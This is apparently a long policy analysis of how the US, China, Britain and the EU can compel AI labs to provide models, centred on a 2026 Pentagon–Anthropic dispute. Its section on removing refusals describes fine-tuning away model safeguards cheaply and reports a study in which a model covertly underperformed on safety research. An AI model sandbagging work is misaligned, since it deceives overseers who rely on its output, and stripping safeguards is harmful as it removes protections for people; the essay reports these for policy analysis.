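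Sanders calls the transfer a tax because governments do not normally owe compensation for taxes. The companies would reply that a levy on a few named firms, payable only in voting shares, is actually a seizure. If it is, the government would owe about $1 trillion in compensation for Anthropic alone.

Dolan notes in the Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* that Trump said his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". But Trump's officials had talked about companies giving up shares voluntarily, which raises no takings problem if the companies really have a choice.

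Other advocates cite the danger of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that rich owners should not control. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that Washington would draw labs and cloud companies into a government-led project as AI neared superintelligence. The project he described was formally voluntary, as *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* (Faster, Please!) explains. Sam Altman has said it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (Futurism).

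Opponents doubt that a state owner would be wise or that any company's lead will last. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) notes that politicians treated Facebook as a permanent public utility shortly before teenagers abandoned it. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that calls for central control accompany every major technological revolution. Dolan adds that state ownership might deter investors and politicise decisions about AI. Intel's shares rose about fivefold in the months after the government bought a stake, which is some evidence against the concern about investors. But Intel was struggling and benefited from official backing, while a lab with customers around the world could lose some of them if Washington owned it.

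Government ownership of the labs would end the bargaining over limits on military use. That is the strongest defence argument for ownership and also its main danger. Where the law sets few limits, a company that refuses a military use can at least make the dispute public, as Anthropic did. If the government owned the labs, a refusal would come from its own employees, and it could classify the dispute.

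## What powers do other governments have?

China has the widest legal claims on its own labs, and its courts are unlikely to refuse them. Britain can order telecoms companies to weaken their own security, and in an emergency it can requisition property without promising to pay. The European Union can require companies to fill some orders first, but the laws that allow this were written for chips and equipment. Outside China, these powers rarely give a government access to a frontier model, because American companies own most of the best ones and control the weights.

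### China

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies "may require" the necessary help, according to China Justice Observer's summary. They may also take over vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must pay for them. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention or a criminal charge.

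The duty to help in Article 7 applies "in accordance with the law", but the law doesn't define the limits of that help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out that the law doesn't name the agencies it empowers either. Unlike the American rules on rated orders, Article 7 lists no grounds for refusal. On its wording, an agency could ask a lab for its model weights or for a version of the model trained not to refuse requests.

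Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that Chinese law doesn't let agencies order backdoors in equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the law hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no practical way to resist the Party. Clarke's point matters more for an AI lab based in Beijing.

#### Mobilisation

China's National Defense Mobilization Law covers war and preparation for it. The Standing Committee of the national legislature adopted a revised version of 82 articles on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October (China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026). Even before the revision, authorities could requisition private resources in wartime and in emergencies short of war, Thorne told a US congressional commission (*China's National Defense Mobilization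 System*, 2024).

*China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, by Kwiatkowski, compares the new law with the 2010 one. Companies must now stockpile technology, data and software, and give priority to supplying them once a mobilisation begins. The state may also expropriate property permanently, whereas the old law allowed only temporary requisition. The Standing Committee can declare a mobilisation over a threat to China's "development interests", an undefined term that could cover foreign sanctions. The law does not exempt foreign-owned companies.

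It is less clear how much of this applies to an AI lab. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from Datenna, which sells research on Chinese firms, says Article 8 explicitly covers AI. However, *China National Defense Mobilization law*, from the Indian think tank CPPR, mentions only "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields". Datenna's list of industries that must provide defence services includes telecoms and cybersecurity but not AI development. The stockpiling duty falls on companies with assigned military research, production or maintenance roles, according to The Western Journal's *China Poises to Flip Its Entire Civilian Economy into War Mode*, which cites the Ministry of Commerce. A lab might therefore avoid that duty unless officials assigned it such a role.

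Expropriating an AI lab would cost the Chinese government less than it would cost the US government. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation, but only for direct economic losses. That limit would probably exclude the future earnings that make up most of a lab's market value.

#### What is known about access to Chinese models

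Several leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of many of their models, so the Chinese military can download them without an order or a contract. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that the army's procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. Those records suggest that the army was buying services built on DeepSeek's models, but they are not evidence that the government compelled the company to provide anything.

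The Chinese state also inspects models. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them technical help. Officials have also tested chatbots before release, mainly for politically unacceptable answers. These tests are compulsory, whereas the US government has so far only asked companies for pre-release testing.

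Claims that Chinese labs secretly hand over unreleased models, or must build special versions for the army, are inferences from the statutes. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman concludes from the April draft of the mobilisation law that the state treats a model like Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot launched in July, as a "mobilizable asset". That is a fair reading of what the state could demand in a war. No order to a lab under either law has become public, but Article 7 requires secrecy, so this is only weak evidence that no orders exist.

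A Chinese lab would have no promising way to challenge an order. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that the courts aren't meaningfully independent of the Communist Party. It adds that Beijing often uses national legislation to codify what local officials already do, so officials may already have been using some of the new powers.

#### Controls on exporting algorithms

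China also restricts exports of technology. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, then needed a licence to sell the algorithm abroad. This gave Beijing a veto over the deal for more than five years. When ByteDance passed control of the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

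This is the closest Chinese parallel to the American export letter of June 2026. Beijing followed a more formal process, publishing a list that named a type of technology before it used the power. China has now also restricted foreign travel by some citizens who know about sensitive technology, according to The Western Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal. A democratic government would struggle to do the same. A travel ban may matter more than a licence requirement for a lab whose most valuable secrets are in its engineers' heads.

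### The United Kingdom

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, UK ministers can block, unwind or attach conditions to the purchase of a company or of valuable know-how. Buyers must notify the government of most deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers could in principle approve the sale of a British lab on condition that it kept serving the armed forces. They can impose such a condition only when there is a deal to review, and the Act reaches back only to November 2020. It therefore does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the London company that now leads Google's AI research. Courts can review these orders, but the High Court gave ministers wide latitude when it rejected the first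 challenge in 2023.

#### Emergencies and war

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further than any American seizure law now in force. In an emergency such as a war or terrorist attack that threatens serious damage to the country's security, ministers can make regulations allowing the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". They must show that existing law is inadequate and that the measure is proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A court can strike them down for breaching human rights, including the right to property. No British government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

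Britain has also kept an older wartime power that needs no statute, the royal prerogative. In 1982 the government used it to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War, including the liner QE2. It is unclear whether the power extends to software. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1965), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament retroactively cancelled the debt by statute the same year. Congress could not cancel compensation owed to an AI lab in this way, because the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation binds Congress as well as the executive.

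#### Technical capability notices and the Apple case

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give a telecoms operator a secret "technical capability notice". The notice can require the operator to maintain the ability to hand over data, including by removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve each notice in advance. The FBI had no such explicit power in the American iPhone cases.

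In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a notice covering encrypted iCloud data of users worldwide. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its strongest encryption option, from Britain rather than comply. The notice leaked, and Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". Under pressure from Washington, the Home Office then replaced it with one limited to British users, before any judge had ruled on whether the original was legal. On 6 October 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes the sequence).

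Apple has since brought a new challenge, arguing that Britain can't order the interception of communications abroad and that the Act doesn't let ministers dictate which security features a company offers (Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*). The tribunal can hold closed hearings that exclude even the claimants, with a lawyer representing their interests. But in April 2025 it refused to hide the existence of the case (Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*), and on 19 November 2026 it ruled that the Home Office must admit to having served a notice. The order stays in force, British users still can't use the feature, and the tribunal expects to hold the final hearing in 2027 (TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*).

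A notice like Apple's could help the police read a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, but it would not give anyone the model. It would also apply only if the lab counts as a telecoms operator, which is arguable under the Act's broad definition. A "national security notice" under the same Act comes closer to providing access to the model. It can require an operator in Britain to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A minister could try to use one to get a London lab's model for GCHQ, though that would be an aggressive reading of a law about communications networks. The lab could respond as Apple did, by withdrawing the product from the country.

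### The European Union

EU countries keep responsibility for their own security, so the EU's powers come from its authority over trade and industry. Three recent laws let the European Commission, the EU's executive, seek priority for certain orders after the Council, which represents national governments, declares a crisis.

| Law | What can get priority | Use for access to a model |
|---|---|---|
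| Chips Act (2023) | Chips from plants with a special EU status or public subsidies | Could help supply computing hardware, though Europe makes almost none of the advanced chips that models run on |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | Goods needed in a crisis, but not chips | Very little, since it was written for physical supplies |
| European Defence Industry Programme (2025) | Defence products and their components | Possible if a model is part of a weapon or command system |

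The Chips Act has the strongest wording. An order under it takes precedence over the plant's other contracts, much like an American rated order. Under the 2024 act, a company may decline a request if it explains why, and is bound only once it accepts. These laws are narrower than the DPA, which covers services and can be used without a declared crisis. No priority order under any of these three laws has become public.

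#### National powers

Individual governments can be much tougher. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. A government that takes over part of an international business, including an AI lab, may find that the rest is abroad and under a foreign government's control.

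France matters most here because it is home to Mistral, the only EU company that comes close to the leading labs. A 2023 amendment to the French defence code lets the government, by cabinet decree, requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a threat to the life of the nation. This wording is broader than that of the American seizure laws, which refer to plants and mines, and could plausibly cover an AI model. France has not needed this power, because its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026.

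#### The AI Act

The EU has one explicit power to demand access to a frontier model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its maker complies with the law or to investigate serious risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it had begun its first enforcement actions by asking providers of advanced models for safety information (UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*).

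The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer right to test models than any American statute gives US officials. The Commission can use this power only to enforce the Act, which does not apply to systems used solely for military or national security purposes. A Commission official who passed a model to a defence ministry would be exceeding that power. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel or reduce its fines.

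### A state without a frontier lab

Most governments have no frontier lab on their territory. They can fine a lab's local subsidiary or ban its product, but a local sales office doesn't hold the model weights and can't make its foreign headquarters send them. A local data centre is a better target, since cloud companies serve some European customers from servers in Europe. Officials who seized the servers might find only an encrypted copy of the model, with the keys in another country. If they got a working copy, the lab would have good reason to cut the country off from newer models.

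The lab's home government can cut off users in other countries. After the June export order, users in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight, and their governments had no legal means to restore access. Open-weight models are the obvious safeguard, because nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded. But the best ones are Chinese, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing them (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

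The European researchers quoted there disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* combines the two approaches. It proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips. It would also invite American firms to build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access. This would be better than a contract alone because the lab would have something to lose, though Washington could still forbid the lab to honour the deal.

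### What allied governments have done since June

Other governments have mostly negotiated. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026) reported that G7 leaders, meeting in Évian days after the order, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. By the end of the month, Austria was urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting would bring the company within reach of European law, but the model weights would first need to leave the United States.

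On 7 July the Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity with nine measures and no new legislation (The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). According to Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission concedes in the plan that opaque processes often determine whether Europeans can get frontier models. Bertuzzi (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations, plus an attempt to negotiate early access with American labs. The EU did get access to Anthropic's most powerful model, but after a delay of about three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 10 September 2026). Approved American organisations had regained access in two weeks.

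Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October. They plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and may run evaluations together (statement reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no promise of access to American models in return.

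European leaders are still divided over whether to build frontier AI. In mid-September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe didn't have to develop frontier technology to benefit from it, a position that Mistral called a strategic mistake (mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026)). But on 3 December eight large European companies pledged joint projects, including new computing capacity from Mistral and ASML, and the Commission is preparing a fund to invest in European technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)). Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the United States has about 75%.

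## Would forced access give the military what it needs?

Forced access would probably give the military a working model for some months. After that, the military would need the lab's help, which an unwilling lab would withhold. The best evidence comes from the reverse case in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude and found out how much it had built around the model.

### Life without Claude

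Most civilian agencies coped easily with Trump's ban. About 100 Treasury engineers wrote code with Claude, and their switch to OpenAI's and Google's tools "proceeded easily", according to a spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on several models, so officials could remove one. But NASA was piloting one chatbot that used Claude and planning another, with no obvious substitute for either. By late March Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its products, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

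Some agencies soon had Claude back. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* reported that health department staff regained access to it and to their old conversations after Judge Lin's March injunction. The Federal Communications Commission cancelled a Claude pilot on 11 March and revived it in July with an 85-day order priced at $1, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*.

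The Pentagon approved xAI for classified work in the last week of February, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. In early March, however, Anthropic's Claude was still the only model running on the classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The order to remove Anthropic's technology covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

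Many users did not want to switch from Claude. Some deliberately delayed because they were still building automated workflows with it, while others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The switch was hardest for the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the defence contractor Palantir. It relied on prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

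The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, and kept using Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Poulson cites reports that Maven, with Claude among its models, supported more than 2,000 strikes in the first 96 hours of the war.

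In June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, more than a month after its own deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

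The BBC's sources contradicted Michael, saying that Claude had still been in use in Maven, and in operations against Iran, only a week earlier. Michael was defending his own policy, but the sources were mostly anonymous and some worked for contractors, so neither account is conclusive. Either way, replacement took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate, during a war and with several rivals eager for the work.

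Those rivals were not equally ready. When the Pentagon announced its eight classified suppliers in May, some had agreements but not yet formal contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). One of the eight, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Michael said Maven's users liked OpenAI's newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

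#### The NSA

The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, but it kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says the Financial Times reported in June that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were inside the agency, customising the Mythos model and helping the agency use it for offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the ban did not apply to this work.

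The Commerce Department's export order then interrupted the NSA's use of Mythos 5. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose the model, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had said that month, citing the NSA's director, that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood an authorised security exercise. Even if the official is right, the agency lost a tool it was using to find holes in its own networks because of an order meant to keep that tool from foreigners. Commerce began readmitting approved organisations a week later.

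It is unclear whether the NSA stopped using Claude in October with everyone else. When a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the department's flat statement to the BBC, and the NSA could still have been using Claude without contradicting it.

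### What a copy of the weights leaves out

If the Pentagon had instead forced Anthropic to hand over Claude's weights, it would also have needed software to serve the model. A frontier model is too large for a single chip, so this software divides it among many chips and schedules requests. Labs write much of it themselves and tune it to particular hardware. Without the lab's software, engineers could probably still get the model running, but slowly and at greater cost.

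| What the model needs | Who usually has it | Could the government get it from an unwilling lab, or without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computing capacity | Cloud companies and the Pentagon | Yes, by contract or rated order |
| Serving software | The lab | Only by obtaining that too, or writing its own |
| Links to data, prompts and workflows | Contractors such as Palantir | Yes, but rebuilding takes months |
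| Security clearances | The government grants them | Yes, though new staff must wait for them |
| New versions | The lab | Not without the lab's engineers |
| People who know the model's habits | The lab | Only by hiring them |

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own chatbot platform, is an example of a model without enough supporting software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it by May. But one official told Vincent in September that the platform offered no API access, so staff could not build agents or connect it to their email. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and the models differed too, but better model weights would not have given the official an API.

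An AI lab's engineers are harder to replace than its machines. The NSA needed Anthropic's engineers on site even though the company wanted the work and cooperated. An order to the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA) could not have forced those engineers to keep working.

### How quickly a frozen copy falls behind

A seized model would stay as it was on the day of the seizure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR (2026), tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's largely software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best new model could handle tasks about three times as long as the seized copy could after six months, and about ten times as long after a year. If certification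 took the 18 months that Saunders feared, the best new model could handle tasks about 32 times as long before anyone had used the copy.

A model that summarises intercepted messages well today will still do so next year. Having an older model matters most in hacking, where the opponent also has new ones. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models broke into its most difficult simulated network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and GPT-6 Astra was available by September, so an agency that seized the best OpenAI model on sale in July would have been a generation behind within about two months.

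Michael made a similar point to Vincent, calling reliance on one supplier a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He said the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". Such frequent changes are a good reason to have several willing suppliers, and they make possession of any one model less valuable.

### Taking out the refusals

Labs train models to refuse some requests. People or other models grade sample answers against written principles, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. To undo this, engineers collect requests the model refuses, prepare the answers they want, and train the model on those until it complies. They then have to check that it still does everything else as well as before.

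Making a model comply can be cheap, but avoiding side effects is harder. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave malicious advice and praised AI rule over humans in conversations unrelated to code. Both experiments used models that are now old, but nobody has a method that guarantees that training a model to change one behavior won't change others.

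Earlier test results no longer apply once these limits are removed, as the law firm Jones Walker argues in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026). The paper goes too far in calling the result "a fundamentally different system" with unpredictable behaviour, since labs routinely lend government testers versions with fewer safeguards, and those versions are recognisably the same models. But if the old model confused ambulances with missile launchers 1% of the time, nobody knows the new model's rate until someone measures it on similar images, with the prompts and software that analysts will use. Skipping that measurement is dangerous in targeting. Much of the controversy over the Iran campaign concerns a strike on a school that killed more than 100 children, though nobody has publicly established whether Claude had any part in it.

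Testers also have to look for failures that aren't obvious from the model's answers. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. An officer may act on a plausible but poor answer instead of turning to another tool, as they could after an open refusal.

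Another problem is that the people retraining the model under compulsion would be working against their will. Michael has said he worries that a rogue developer might "poison the model" (Fortune, 2026). He also complained on CNBC that Claude's built-in "policy preference" could "pollute" the supply chain and leave soldiers with ineffective weapons (The Decoder, *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*). If he is right, that is an argument against an order that removes only usage limits, since the preferences would stay in the weights.

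### Staff, contractors and investors

Employees can make forced work slow or impossible by leaving, and rival labs would quickly hire many of them. But in 2026, protest did little to stop companies that were willing to do military work. In the week Google's classified deal became known, hundreds of its employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such work, arguing that secrecy would keep them from knowing about harmful uses. Google went ahead, though similar protests in 2018 had helped end its part in Project Maven. An order against a lab's wishes might provoke more resistance, since management and staff would be on the same side.

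No leading American lab stayed out of defence work, and Anthropic sent engineers to the NSA while it was suing the Pentagon. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had a clearer effect on contractors. J2 Ventures, an investor, said that ten companies it backs had stopped using Claude for defence purposes, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that the exclusion had raised the regulatory risk to defence contractors of using American AI, relative to Chinese models with published weights. Duffy has a point about legal uncertainty, but the comparison leaves out the ban that Congress had already placed on Pentagon purchases from DeepSeek.

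Investors were much less worried than Anthropic's lawyers had predicted. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share sale while the exclusion was still in force, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported. The next morning Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, and the shares fell most of the way back to $83. They were already falling, so it is hard to know how much he contributed, and they had recovered by 1 December. Seizing the weights or the company would worry investors more, because they would doubt whether the lab still owned what it sold.

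### Was the threat enough?

The events of 2026 only partly support former judge James Baker's point that a government can win a company's agreement just by having a legal power available.

| Lab and date | What the government held over it | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | An open threat of a DPA order or exclusion | Refused to drop its two limits |
| OpenAI, February | No public threat, but Anthropic's treatment was in plain view | Accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept control of its filters |
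| Anthropic, June | An export order already in force | Promised testers early access and computing power |
| OpenAI, June | No order, but Anthropic's best models were offline | Released GPT-5.6 to a small group first |
| Both, autumn | An NSA request with no clear legal power behind it | Restricted access to their findings but announced no pause |

OpenAI's staged release in June fits Baker's argument best, because no law required it. The February deals fit it less well than their timing suggests. Michigan Public reported on 27 February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to any lawful use under their existing contracts. Anthropic's exclusion cannot explain that concession because it came afterward, but Hegseth's ultimatum three days earlier and the prospect of taking over Anthropic's work might have contributed.

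The reason may not matter to the Pentagon. It wanted a frontier model on classified networks without Anthropic's two limits, and by October it had several, from labs that wanted the business and provided engineers and updates. A Defense Production Act order to Anthropic in February would have given it one reluctant supplier.

The threat failed against Anthropic, and carrying it out has probably made it less effective. Before February, labs could only guess what would happen if they refused the Pentagon. Anthropic and its competitors now have a rough idea. Anthropic lost defence work and faced nine months of litigation, but investors have so far been willing to support its share price.
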